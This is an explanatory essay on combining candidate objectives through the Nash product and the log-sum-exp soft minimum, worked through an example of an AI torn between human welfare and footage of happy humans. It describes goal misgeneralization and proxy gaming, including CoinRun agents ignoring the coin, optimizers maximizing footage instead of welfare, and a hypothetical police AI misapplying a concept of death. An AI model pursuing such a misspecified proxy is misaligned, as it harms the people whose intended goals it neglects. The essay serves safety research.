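# The Nash product of utility gains as a soft minimum over candidate objectives

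## Candidate objectives, gains and the risk of a wrong proxy

The Nash product is a rule for choosing one outcome when several measures of value disagree. It multiplies together the improvements on each measure over a fixed starting point, and selects the outcome with the largest product. The mathematician John Nash proposed the rule in 1950 for bargaining between two people. A single agent that is unsure what to pursue can use the same rule, with candidate objectives in place of the bargainers. Because a product is zero whenever one of its factors is zero, the rule behaves somewhat like a minimum. It is therefore comparable to the soft minimum, a smooth formula whose value stays close to the smallest of several numbers. Both are ways to hedge between objectives, which matters in AI safety because a system can easily acquire an objective that matches its designers' intentions in every situation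 it has met so far but in few others.

### Why the same data fit several objectives

Stuart Armstrong, formerly of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and later of the start-up Aligned AI, has a standard example in which an AI learns from videos of happy humans. Two reward functions (rules that score what happens) that fit the videos are "make humans happy" and "make videos of happy humans". A powerful enough optimizer of the second would fill the universe with such videos. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, Armstrong grants that the second kind of reward function is always the best explanation of the training data, because it fits them perfectly. He hopes that the next-best explanation will be about actual people. An AI with a decent model of the world will include people who are sometimes happy and sometimes sad, and fitting the videos to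 them is far easier than fitting the videos to stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He strongly believes this but says he has not proven it.

Each of the two readings is a *candidate objective*, one of n utility or reward functions u_i that might be the right one.

Collecting more videos of the same kind does not separate the two objectives. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives when both have the same optimal policies under every distribution of situations that training covers. Suppose the second objective also leads to very bad results, judged by the first, somewhere outside training. They prove that a training method indifferent between equally capable agents may then produce one that pursues the second objective in new situations, but they don't give a probability for this.

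Even when training includes situations that distinguish the two objectives, a policy that pursues the wrong one is still approximately optimal in expected reward if those situations are rare, as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) points out. The general reason is that any sample is finite. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) observe that far more predictors agree with a finite sample than are optimal for the world the sample came from.

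This has happened in small systems. CoinRun is a platform game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. In the training levels the coin is always at the right-hand end, so "reach the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman, Armstrong and colleagues, 2023) recounts that when experimenters moved the coin, the agents tended to ignore it and run to the right. The same thing happens to human concepts. Before the twentieth century, a stopped heart was a good definition of death because the other features of death accompanied it. The paper gives the example of a hypothetical police AI that still uses this definition and arrests heart transplant surgeons. It uses the term *model splintering* for cases where features that used to occur together no longer do, so the concept built on them no longer refers to one thing.

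The proposed remedy, *concept extrapolation*, is to extend a concept safely past the point where it splinters. In Armstrong's account, the AI first generates the different things its reward could mean, and then something has to choose among them. Ideally the AI asks its designers. If it can't, Armstrong suggests that it maximize a conservative mix of the candidates, such as the sum of the logarithms of the two rewards, which ranks outcomes exactly as their product does. He expects this to produce many videos of happy humans and many happy humans. In CoinRun, an agent with a conservative mix would go right and pick up the coin on the way. Some of the effort is wasted, which the designers accept because they don't know which reward is the right one.

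A formula for combining candidate objectives can protect only the candidates on its list. *When Goodharting is optimal* calls the case where the ideal reward function has a low probability, or is missing from the list altogether, probably the most important problem in the area. This is a serious worry for the happy-humans story, because a rich world model allows an enormous number of interpretations of the same videos, and it is not obvious that many of them involve anyone being happy. Everything that follows therefore assumes that the right candidate is on the list.

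### Utility, baseline and gain

A *utility function* assigns a number to every outcome so that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. An option may be a *lottery*, which is a random choice among other options with known probabilities. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of those options' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

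Preferences do not determine a unique utility function. If u represents an agent's preferences, then so does au + b for any positive a, as Nash noted in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, with different zeros and degree sizes but the same ordering of temperatures. A utility of 40 points therefore means nothing by itself, and 40 points on one candidate objective cannot be compared with 30 on another without a way to put both on a common scale.

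Half of this freedom is easy to remove. Choose a *baseline*, the outcome or policy against which to measure improvement. Bargaining theory calls it the disagreement point, because it is what the parties get if they fail to agree. The *gain* g_i is then the value of candidate u_i minus its value at the baseline. The derivation takes one line. Write x for the outcome and d for the baseline, and replace u_i with au_i + b:

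(a·u_i(x) + b) − (a·u_i(d) + b) = a·(u_i(x) − u_i(d)) = a·g_i

Using gains removes the constant b but not the multiplier a, so a gain has a meaningful zero while its unit remains a matter of convention. Somebody has to choose the baseline that sets this zero. "The agent makes no effort in either direction" is a common choice, but the discussion under *When Goodharting is optimal* acknowledges that such default states are tricky and often subjective to define.

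The *feasible set* is the set of all combinations of gains that the agent can bring about. With two candidates, it can be drawn in the plane, with one point for each achievable pair (g_1, g_2). If the agent can use lotteries, the feasible set of expected gains is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For example, if the only possible outcomes are (100, 0) and (0, 10,000), choosing between them with a fair coin gives expected gains of (50, 5,000), halfway along the line, although one candidate gains nothing whichever way the coin lands.

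### Goodhart's law

A *proxy* is a measure that stands in for a goal. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once the authorities used them for control. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), the popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is Strathern's generalization. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) states more precisely that optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and distinguishes four kinds of collapse. In the causal kind, the optimizer's own intervention breaks the relationship. In the adversarial kind, another agent with different goals breaks it. Selecting for a high proxy score is enough to produce the other two, the regressional and extremal kinds.

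Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so picking the highest scores picks high noise along with high value. For example, suppose the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and equal variance. The expected value of the goal is then half the score, so an option that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. A higher score still means a better option on average. Extremal Goodhart can be much worse. It occurs when very high scores arise in conditions unlike those in which anyone checked the proxy, where the old relationship between proxy and goal may not hold. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the strength it was built for.

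The footage objective is mostly an extremal problem. At ordinary levels, footage of happy people comes from filming happy people. An agent that wants vastly more of it will eventually find that it can produce the footage without the people.

*Proxy divergence* is the gap that opens between a measured objective and the intended one when an agent optimizes the measured one hard. How bad it gets depends on how often extreme errors occur compared with extreme successes. Maier and colleagues summarize recent mathematical results on this. If the error (proxy minus goal) has thinner tails than the goal, further optimization keeps helping. As the error's tails grow heavier, optimization becomes useless and then harmful, with the expected value of the goal falling as the proxy rises. The proofs cover particular families of distributions. Maier and colleagues also argue that the harmful regime is a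 plausible default for general-purpose AI. This claim is much more speculative because, by their own account, nobody can write down the true goal, which makes it impossible to inspect the tails.

### The running example

An agent has 100 units of resources and two candidate objectives: u_1 is human welfare ("make humans happy") and u_2 is footage ("make videos of happy humans"). Each unit that it spends on welfare adds 1 point of welfare gain and no footage. Each unit that it spends on footage adds 100 points of footage gain and no welfare. Spending nothing is the baseline. With x units on welfare and y on footage,

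g_1 = x, g_2 = 100y, where x + y ≤ 100.

The feasible set is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (100, 0) and (0, 10,000). It is already convex, so lotteries add no new points.

Now suppose the agent maximizes the plain sum of the gains, x + 100y. Moving one unit from welfare to footage loses 1 point and gains 100, a net improvement of 99, however little welfare is left. The agent therefore moves every unit to footage.

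| Units on welfare | Units on footage | Welfare gain | Footage gain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 5,000 | 5,050 |
| 1 | 99 | 1 | 9,900 | 9,901 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

If welfare was the right objective, the agent has delivered 0 of a possible 100 points. No bug caused this, since the agent did maximize the sum. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites a definition under which the sum is a *hackable* proxy for welfare, because it ranks some policy above another that is better for welfare. Any two rows of the table are an example.

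Weighting the candidates by their probability helps less than one might hope. If welfare has probability p of being right, a unit spent on welfare is worth p and a unit spent on footage is worth 100(1 − p). The agent therefore funds welfare only when p is above 100/101, or about 99% (also a derivation). If the designers gave welfare a probability of 98%, the agent would still spend everything on footage. *When Goodharting is optimal* describes the general pattern, in which the agent puts its effort into whichever reward functions are easy to optimize and not too unlikely, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who overestimated the prize.

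The essay addresses that problem by putting all the reward functions on a common scale. This removes the factor of 100, which may only reflect a choice of unit. If footage is counted in hundreds of points, each candidate gains 1 point per unit of resources. But then every way of spending the full 100 units gives the same sum, and the slightest difference in probability makes the agent spend everything on the likelier candidate. This happens because a sum has constant returns, so the last unit of footage counts for as much as the first. The essay illustrates the effect with a robot that earns reward for each turn it spends on one of two squares but is unsure which square counts. With constant returns, the robot goes to the likelier square and stays there, whereas with even mildly diminishing returns, the best policy visits both squares infinitely often.

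The logarithm of a product of gains has diminishing returns in each gain, and a soft minimum gives most of its weight to the lowest gain, so either might be expected to keep some resources on welfare. But neither contains any information about which candidate is right, and designers who knew that would not need a mix. The same formula has to work whether the intended objective was happy humans or videos. Does either method protect the right candidate when nobody knows which one it is?

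## How a product of gains penalizes a candidate near zero

If the agent in the running example maximizes the product of the two gains instead of their sum, it spends 50 units on welfare and 50 on footage, for gains of 50 and 5,000. Maximizing the sum left welfare with nothing. In a product, unlike a sum, the value of one more point depends on how many points that candidate already has.

### The product and its logarithm

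For n candidates, the *Nash product* is

N = g_1 · g_2 · … · g_n.

The agent considers only outcomes that leave every candidate at or above the baseline, and picks the one with the largest N. A weighted form raises each gain to a power:

N_w = g_1^(w_1) · g_2^(w_2) · … · g_n^(w_n),

where the weights w_i are positive and add up to 1. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, interprets each exponent as one party's bargaining power. An agent that is unsure of its objective might use each candidate's probability instead, but that is a different idea and needs its own justification.

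The logarithm of the weighted product is a weighted sum:

log N_w = w_1 log g_1 + … + w_n log g_n = Σ w_i log g_i.

The logarithm is an increasing function, so the outcome that maximizes N_w also maximizes this sum. *Easier, but Not Easy* (2026), which studies how to compute such maxima when dividing items among people, uses the sum to judge a transfer by the recipient's marginal gain minus the donor's marginal loss. It uses the product for exact comparisons, because a computer can multiply fractions without rounding.

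The sum also shows how much each candidate's next point counts. Differentiating it with respect to g_i (a derivation) gives

∂(Σ w_j log g_j)/∂g_i = w_i/g_i.

This is the *marginal weight* of candidate i. With equal weights, a point for a candidate whose gain is 1 counts 100 times as much as a point for a candidate whose gain is 100. Differentiating the product itself gives N_w · w_i/g_i, the same weights multiplied by a common positive factor, so the two versions rank small changes the same way. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (2026) applies the same relation to costs.

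An agent that has put 1 unit into welfare and 99 into footage has gains of 1 and 9,900. Moving one more unit to welfare raises that gain from 1 to 2 and lowers the footage gain to 9,800. The sum of the gains falls by 99, but their product rises from 9,900 to 19,600, because the welfare gain doubles while the footage gain falls by only about 1%.

### Trading in percentages

Two small changes cancel in the weighted score when w_1 · (change in g_1)/g_1 + w_2 · (change in g_2)/g_2 = 0. With equal weights, a 1% increase in one candidate's gain offsets a 1% decrease in another's, whether the decreasing gain is 5 points or 5 million. Large changes at equal weights cancel when the ratios of new to old gain multiply to 1, so the percentages differ. If one gain falls by 20%, to 0.8 times its old value, the other must rise by 25%, to 1/0.8 = 1.25 times its old value.

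A hundredfold fall in one gain needs a hundredfold rise in another to keep the product the same. If the agent cut welfare from 50 to 0.5, it would have to raise footage from 5,000 to 500,000 points, fifty times as many as it could produce with all its resources.

Only proportional exchange leads to the Nash product. Under this rule, multiplying one gain by any positive number T and dividing another by T leaves the value unchanged. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (2026), a paper on fair division, uses a function with this property in a proof. Such a function can depend only on the product of the gains. For positive gains (g_1, g_2), multiplying the first by g_2 and dividing the second by g_2 gives (g_1·g_2, 1), which has the same value and contains only the product. Repeating the step handles any number of candidates. Anyone who accepts proportional exchange at every level, and wants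 larger gains to count as better, must therefore accept the Nash product.

With unequal weights, offsetting a hundredfold fall in g_1 requires g_2 to rise by a factor of 100^(w_1/w_2). If welfare (g_1) has a weight of 0.8 and footage (g_2) has a weight of 0.2, the factor is 100 million. If the weights are swapped, the factor is only about 3.2, so a candidate with a low weight has much weaker protection against a large fall.

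### The score near zero

Suppose one gain, g_1, shrinks towards zero while every other gain g_j stays below some fixed ceiling M_j. Then

Σ w_i log g_i ≤ w_1 log g_1 + Σ_{j≠1} w_j log M_j.

As one candidate's gain approaches zero, its logarithm tends to minus infinity. The other gains have ceilings, so they can add at most a constant to the logarithm of the product, which therefore also tends to minus infinity. Without ceilings, another gain might grow enough to make up for the fall. When a gain is exactly zero, the product is zero, and its logarithm is minus infinity by the usual convention.

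In the running example, the ceiling on footage is 10,000. The table shows the unweighted product and the sum of the natural logarithms for several ways of spending all 100 units.

| Units on welfare | Welfare gain | Footage gain | Product | Sum of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 99 | 100 | 9,900 | 9.20 |
| 75 | 75 | 2,500 | 187,500 | 12.14 |
| 50 | 50 | 5,000 | 250,000 | 12.43 |
| 25 | 25 | 7,500 | 187,500 | 12.14 |
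| 1 | 1 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 9,999 | 99.99 | 4.61 |
| 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | −∞ |

The sum of logs falls without limit as welfare approaches zero, but it falls slowly. Once footage is close to its ceiling, each further tenfold cut in welfare lowers the sum by about 2.3. A tiny gain is allowed, but it scores badly against the alternatives, and here the agent has much better ones.

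If x units go to welfare, the product is x · 100(100 − x). Its derivative, 100(100 − 2x), is zero at x = 50, so the best split is even. Under the sum, the factor of 100 put every unit into footage, but here it multiplies every option equally and doesn't affect the choice. The product is also fairly flat near its peak. A split of 40 and 60 has 96% of the maximum, so the formula penalizes extreme splits heavily but moderate departures from the middle only slightly.

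With weights w on welfare and 1 − w on footage in the product, the agent spends 100w units on welfare. If the designers assigned welfare a probability of 98% and used their probabilities as weights, the agent would spend 98 units on welfare, whereas it spent none under the probability-weighted sum.

The even split depends on each candidate's gain being proportional to the resources spent on it. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a country that wants to join negotiate over a tariff rate t between 0 and 1. If the Union's gain is 1 − t and the country's is t, the Nash product is largest at t = 1/2. If the country's gain is instead the square root of t, the product is largest at t = 1/3, because raising t by 1% adds only about half a percent to the country's gain. Likewise, an agent in the running example would give footage only a third of its resources if footage grew with the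 square root of spending.

### A guaranteed share for every candidate

Engineers who share out capacity on telecommunications networks use the same rule and call it *proportional fairness*. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) defines an outcome as proportionally fair if no feasible alternative makes the sum of the proportional changes positive. At the even split, moving 10 units to welfare raises one gain by 20% and lowers the other by 20%, so the sum is zero. At gains of 1 and 9,900, moving one unit gives a sum of about +99%, so that outcome is not proportionally fair.

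When the feasible set is convex, moving from the outcome with the largest Nash product to any other feasible outcome never produces a positive sum of proportional changes in the gains. If it did, a small step towards that other outcome would raise the sum of the logs of the gains, and therefore their product, so the starting point could not have been the maximum.

This gives a guarantee, by the following derivation. Let g_i* be candidate i's gain at the largest Nash product, and let M_i be the most it could gain in any feasible outcome that leaves nobody below the baseline. Proportional fairness says that the ratios g_j/g_j*, summed over all n candidates, come to at most n for any such outcome. Apply this to the outcome that is best for candidate i. Its own ratio is M_i/g_i* and the others are not negative, so M_i/g_i* ≤ n, and

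g_i* ≥ M_i/n.

Each of the n candidates gets at least 1/n of its maximum possible gain, or at least a fraction w_i if the candidates are weighted. So the product protects the right candidate without anyone knowing which one it is, provided it is on the list. But with two candidates, even designers whose first guess was right may get only half of the gain that was possible.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the list grows. With 1,000 candidates it is only 0.1% of the maximum, which is a problem if the same videos have that many readings. Duplicates also shift the allocation. If the agent lists footage twice, perhaps because it treats two video formats as separate objectives when the same recordings satisfy both equally well, it maximizes x · (100y)² and welfare gets 33 units instead of 50. Weights can correct for this, but only if someone notices that the two candidates are nearly the same.

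### Nash's barter example

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash listed a few conditions that a reasonable bargain should satisfy and proved that only the outcome with the largest product of gains satisfies them all. On a graph of the two gains, outcomes with equal products lie on a hyperbola, and the solution is the point where the highest reachable hyperbola touches the feasible set.

In Nash's example, two people, Bill and Jack, can swap belongings but have no money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Based on his table of utilities, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60.

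The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so a rule that maximized the sum of gains would leave it with Bill. Bill would then gain 14 and Jack 4. The sum would be larger than if Jack got the ball (18 against 17), but the product would be smaller (56 against 60). Giving Jack the ball reduces Bill's gain by about 14% and increases Jack's by 25%.

### Does the product mean anything?

Utility numbers are meant to be weighted by probability and summed, which gives an expected utility. It is much less obvious what a product of utilities measures. The 250,000 in the running example is in units of welfare points times footage points, so it does not measure how much better off any person or objective is.

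Rubinstein, Thomson and Safra (1992) complained in *On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution and Its Extension* that "the meaning of the product of two von Neumann–Morgenstern utility numbers is unclear". Bastianello and LiCalzi (2018), who quote this complaint in *The probability to reach an agreement as a foundation for axiomatic bargaining*, think it is one reason why economists often use the Nash solution in models but hardly anybody uses it in real negotiations. According to *On the meaning of the Nash product* (2003), Osborne and Rubinstein also wrote in a 1994 textbook that the product had no straightforward interpretation.

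There was already a partial answer in a theory that the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen published in 1930, twenty years before Nash's paper. Dias and Vetschera (2019), in *Outside options and confidence in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining*, set it out step by step. Each party has an offer on the table and can either accept the other's offer or insist on its own. Insisting risks a breakdown, which leaves both with a gain of zero. Suppose my offer would give me a gain of A and yours would give me B. If I insist and the talks break down with probability p, I can expect (1 − p)A. I am indifferent between insisting and accepting when this equals B, at

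p = (A − B)/A.

Under Zeuthen's rule, the party that would lose the smaller fraction of its gain by accepting the other's offer makes the next concession. The party with proportionally more to lose can hold out, so it concedes less.

Suppose two people negotiate over the agent's 100 units, one on behalf of each candidate. The welfare advocate proposes 90 units for welfare, which gives gains of 90 for welfare and 1,000 for footage. The footage advocate proposes 20 units for welfare, which gives gains of 20 and 8,000. If each accepted the other's plan, welfare would lose 70/90, or 78%, of its gain, and footage would lose 7,000/8,000, or 88%. The welfare advocate concedes because welfare would lose the smaller share. The welfare advocate's proposal also has the smaller product of gains, 90,000 against 160,000.

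This is no coincidence. Write (a_1, a_2) for the gains under the first party's offer and (b_1, b_2) for those under the second's. The first party has the smaller fraction to lose when

(a_1 − b_1)/a_1 < (b_2 − a_2)/b_2,

which simplifies to a_1·a_2 < b_1·b_2. The party whose offer has the smaller product always concedes, and it does so by making an offer with a larger product than its opponent's. If the welfare advocate now asks for 75 units, the product is 187,500 and it is the footage advocate's turn. The offers converge on the even split. Bishop (1964), in *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining*, credits John Harsanyi with translating Zeuthen's theory into utilities and showing that it leads to Nash's outcome.

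On this account, nobody needs to know what 250,000 means. Each party compares one of its own gains with another, so the units cancel, and the product is just a convenient way to work out who should concede. I think this answers the complaint well for bargaining, although the account has gaps.

Dias and Vetschera point out that each party worries the other will walk out, although neither is considering it. Each also treats its offer as final while expecting further rounds. Their repaired version lets better outside options turn up during the talks and leads to a weighted Nash product whose exponents reflect each negotiator's confidence.

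Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2024), in *Bargaining via Weber's law*, derive the Nash product without using a threat of breakdown. Weber's law, from the psychology of perception, holds that people notice a change only when it exceeds some fraction of the starting amount. If both bargainers perceive gains this way and the fraction is small, they reach the Nash solution. A bargainer who notices smaller changes gets a larger exponent in the product.

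Bastianello and LiCalzi offer another reading of the Nash product, in which a mediator proposes a deal and each of two parties accepts it with some probability. If the parties decide independently, the probability that both accept is the product of their individual acceptance probabilities.

These interpretations fit a single uncertain agent less well. A candidate objective cannot leave a negotiation or perceive anything. A mediator needs both parties to accept, whereas the agent's designers only need the plan to score well on the right objective. Zeuthen's way of comparing two plans still applies when each candidate ranks a different one higher. For each candidate, the agent calculates what fraction of the gain would be lost by switching from the higher-ranked plan to the other, then chooses the plan that avoids the larger fractional loss. This gives the product a clear meaning for two candidates,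 but it doesn't explain why an agent unsure of its objective should care about fractional losses.

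## How the log-sum-exp soft minimum works

Designers who see no reason to care about fractional losses could protect the worst-off candidate directly by telling the agent to maximize the smallest gain. In the running example, the agent would then spend about 99 units on welfare and 1 on footage, which makes both gains about 99. But the minimum depends only on the lowest gain. Gains of (50, 50) and (50, 5,000) score the same, so when welfare is the lower gain, the agent has no reason to get more footage, even if doing so would take nothing from welfare. The minimum also has a kink wherever two gains tie, which causes trouble for algorithms that find a maximum by following slopes, because the best outcome is often a tie. The soft minimum fixes both problems but introduces a small error.

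### The formula and its bounds

For gains g_1, …, g_n and a positive sharpness β, the *soft minimum* is

S = −(1/β) log Σ exp(−β g_i).

The lowest gain has the largest term exp(−β g_i), so it dominates the sum. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −1/β then converts the result back into points.

Write m for the smallest gain. Its term is one of the n terms in the sum and no other term is larger, so

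exp(−βm) ≤ Σ exp(−β g_i) ≤ n · exp(−βm).

Taking logarithms and dividing by −β, which reverses the inequalities, gives

m − (log n)/β ≤ S ≤ m.

*What Is the Log-Sum-Exp Function?* (2021) has the same two-line proof for the mirror-image formula, which approximates the maximum. With two candidates and β = 0.1, the soft minimum is at most 6.9 points below the true minimum, and the gap is widest when the gains are equal. Gains of (50, 50) score 43.1 and gains of (50, 5,000) score 50.0, so the agent now has a reason to take the free footage.

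A second version puts 1/n inside the logarithm:

S′ = −(1/β) log((1/n) Σ exp(−β g_i)) = S + (log n)/β.

It lies between m and m + (log n)/β, and equals the common value when all the gains are the same. Since the two versions differ by a constant, an agent makes the same choice whichever one it maximizes. Asadi and Littman (2016) call this formula *mellowmax* in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*. They use it mostly to approximate a maximum, but note that it approaches the minimum when its parameter is large and negative.

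We can also derive from the bounds a limit on how badly the agent can do by the standard of the hard minimum. Let m* be the largest minimum gain that any feasible outcome offers. The outcome that achieves m* has a soft minimum of at least m* − (log n)/β, and the agent's choice has a soft minimum at least as high. Since an outcome's smallest gain is never below its soft minimum, the smallest gain from the agent's choice is also at least m* − (log n)/β. With 1,000 candidates and β = 0.1, it can fall short of m* by up to 69 points. That is tolerable if m* is in the thousands, but the guarantee is useless if m* is 50.

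No comparable smooth formula can stay much closer to the minimum than log-sum-exp does. Samakhoana and Grimmer (2025) prove this for the maximum in *An Elementary Proof of the Near Optimality of LogSumExp Smoothing*, and reversing the signs carries the result over to the minimum. They consider convex formulas that never fall below the maximum and whose slopes change no faster than those of log-sum-exp. For large n and β = 1, every such formula has a largest error of at least about 0.81 log n, compared with log n for log-sum-exp. For two inputs, the largest error must be at least 0.5, compared with 0.69 for log-sum-exp, and they construct a formula whose largest error is exactly 0.5.

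A computer needs some care with the exponentials. If β = 10 and both gains are 99, each term is exp(−990), which ordinary double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The standard remedy is to subtract the smallest gain first:

S = m − (1/β) log Σ exp(−β(g_i − m)).

One of the terms is now exp(0) = 1, so the sum can't vanish.

### What one more point is worth

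Differentiating S with respect to g_i (a derivation) gives the marginal weight of candidate i:

π_i = exp(−β g_i) / Σ exp(−β g_j).

The marginal weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. A one-point gain for any candidate raises the soft minimum, and a gain for the lowest candidate raises it most. Other smooth versions of the minimum also have non-negative weights that add up to 1. Samakhoana and Grimmer prove that the slopes of any convex function within a fixed distance of the maximum have these properties, and the same holds for concave functions within a fixed distance of the minimum.

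The ratio of two marginal weights is

π_1/π_2 = exp(β(g_2 − g_1)),

which depends only on the difference between the gains. At β = 0.1, a point for a candidate that is 23 points behind another counts ten times as much, and at 46 points behind it counts a hundred times as much. It makes no difference whether the gains are 1 and 47 or 1,001 and 1,047. Under the Nash product with equal weights, the ratio of marginal weights is 47 in the first case and about 1.05 in the second. The product trades in percentages, and the soft minimum trades in points.

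The soft minimum doesn't magnify errors, because the marginal weights add up to 1. If the agent's estimate of every gain is within 2 points of the truth, its soft minimum is also within 2 points. Asadi and Littman prove this property for mellowmax and call it *non-expansion*. At high sharpness, however, a small change in the estimates can shift nearly all the marginal weight to a different candidate.

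The soft minimum is also concave. eCampusOntario's *Log-Sum-Exp (LSE) Function and Properties* proves that the soft maximum is convex and increasing, and reversing the signs of its inputs and output gives the soft minimum, turning convex into concave. When the feasible set is convex, as it is in the running example, an algorithm that maximizes a concave function by moving uphill can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one.

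### The running example at different levels of sharpness

At the best split, moving a little of the budget in either direction changes nothing. A unit of resources buys 1 point of welfare or 100 points of footage, so the marginal weight of welfare must be 100 times that of footage. With β = 0.1 (a derivation),

g_2 − g_1 = log(100)/0.1 ≈ 46.05.

Substituting g_1 = x and g_2 = 100(100 − x) gives 10,000 − 101x = 46.05, so x ≈ 98.6. The agent spends about 98.6 units on welfare and 1.4 on footage, for gains of about 98.6 and 145.

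The marginal weight of welfare at this point is 100/101, which is also the probability threshold for funding welfare under the probability-weighted sum. That sum's weights are fixed in advance, but the soft minimum gives welfare more weight as it falls behind, so the agent stops moving resources to footage long before welfare runs out.

The agent has delivered almost 99% of what was possible if welfare was the right objective, but only 1.4% if footage was, compared with 50% for footage under the Nash product. Footage does so badly because its points are easy to produce, and 145 points of footage already exceed 98.6 points of welfare. Measuring footage in a different unit would change the split.

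Solving the same equation for other values of β gives the following results.

| Sharpness β | Units on welfare (= welfare gain) | Footage gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 0.0005 | 7.8 | 9,218 |
| 0.001 | 53.4 | 4,659 |
| 0.01 | 94.5 | 555 |
| 0.1 | 98.6 | 145 |
| 1 | 98.96 | 103.6 |
| Hard minimum | 99.01 | 99.01 |

As β grows, the maximum error (log n)/β shrinks to zero and both versions of the formula approach the hard minimum. As β approaches zero, the 1/n version approaches the arithmetic mean of the gains, ḡ. For small β, exp(−β g_i) is close to 1 − β g_i, so the average inside the logarithm is close to 1 − βḡ. Its logarithm is close to −βḡ, and multiplying by −1/β gives ḡ. The version without 1/n goes to minus infinity instead, because it has the extra term −(log n)/β.

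The mean ranks outcomes as the plain sum does, which is why an agent with β = 0.0004 spends everything on footage. Welfare gets something only when β exceeds log(100)/10,000, or about 0.00046. The even split that the Nash product selects corresponds to a β of about 0.00093, but nobody would pick that value without already wanting an even split. An instruction to use a soft minimum is therefore incomplete without a value for β, because depending on β it can mean almost anything between the plain sum and the hard minimum.

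At β = 0.1, little else about the list of candidates affects the allocation. If the agent mistakenly lists footage twice, log(100) becomes log(200) and welfare gets 98.5 units instead of 98.6. Under the Nash product, the same mistake cut welfare from 50 units to 33. Probabilities also have little effect. If the designers replace 1/n inside the logarithm with each candidate's probability, the agent spends 98.9 units on welfare when welfare has a 98% probability of being right, and 98.2 units when that probability is 2% (also derivations). This is reassuring if the probabilities are guesswork, but if they contain real information, the soft minimum makes little use of it.

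### Armstrong's smooth minimum

Armstrong, who suggested the sum of logarithms for the happy-humans problem, has also written down a "smooth minimum", for combining one person's preferences about what kind of person to be. He is comfortable adding up his utilities for reducing existential risk and reducing poverty, even if the best plan then serves only one of them. He also values being generous and reading interesting books, and here he would complain if he never did one of them again. For this second kind of preference he proposed "something like" an average with exponential weights. With a coefficient of 1 on each utility, a sharpness β added, and gains in place of utilities, it is

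A = Σ g_i exp(−β g_i) / Σ exp(−β g_j) = Σ π_i g_i.

This formula averages the gains using the soft minimum's marginal weights. The result also stays close to the smallest gain, so the two formulas are easy to confuse.

But A can fall when a candidate improves. With β = 1 and gains of (0, 3), the score is 3e⁻³/(1 + e⁻³), or about 0.142. If the second gain rises to 4 and the first stays at 0, the score roughly halves to 4e⁻⁴/(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 0.072. The adjustable coefficient on each utility in Armstrong's original formula doesn't prevent this, because for gains of (0, t) the score is a constant times t/(1 + eᵗ), which peaks at t ≈ 1.28 and then falls towards zero.

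The derivative shows what goes wrong (a derivation):

∂A/∂g_i = π_i · (1 − β(g_i − A)).

Raising g_i increases candidate i's contribution, but it also shifts weight away from i and towards the lower gains. Once g_i is more than 1/β above the average, the shift in weight has the larger effect and the slope becomes negative.

In the running example, this does little harm at first. With β = 0.1, an agent that maximizes A spends 98.9 units on welfare, for gains of about 98.9 in welfare and 111 in footage. If somebody then offered it free recordings that would raise the footage gain to 150, it would refuse them, because accepting would lower its score from 101.7 to 99.2. If it already had the recordings, it would delete some.

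Wilkin and Beliakov (2014), in *Weakly monotone averaging functions*, study averages like this one, whose weights depend on the values being averaged. In image clean-up, they accept that such an average may fall when one value rises, because a single bright pixel may be noise. In a decision problem, they note, an improvement on one criterion should not lower the overall score. They also cite a condition sufficient to prevent this. For exponential weights, after a change of sign, it requires all the gains to lie within 1/β of each other (a derivation), or 10 points when β = 0.1, but the gains in the running example can differ by 10,000. A still rises when every gain rises by the same amount, so an improvement can lower A only if it raises some gains more than others.

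Log-sum-exp doesn't have this defect, because its slope in g_i is simply π_i, which is always positive. At β = 1, the soft minimum of (0, 3) is −0.049 and that of (0, 4) is −0.018, which is higher, as it should be. The two formulas are related by

S = A − H/β, where H = −Σ π_i log π_i.

H is the *entropy* of the marginal weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread. When the second gain rises from 3 to 4, the average A falls by 0.070. But the weights become more concentrated on the first candidate, so H falls by 0.101, and S rises by the difference, about 0.03.

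The slopes of A add up to 1, as those of S do, so when one slope is negative the others add up to more than 1, and errors in the gains can grow. Asadi and Littman showed the effect in reinforcement learning, where an agent repeatedly updates its estimates of how good each action is. They used the same average with the sign of the exponent reversed, so that it approximates the maximum. In a problem with only two states and two actions, there were two sets of estimates that further updates would leave unchanged, and a standard learning algorithm moved back and forth between them without settling. With mellowmax, there was only one such set.

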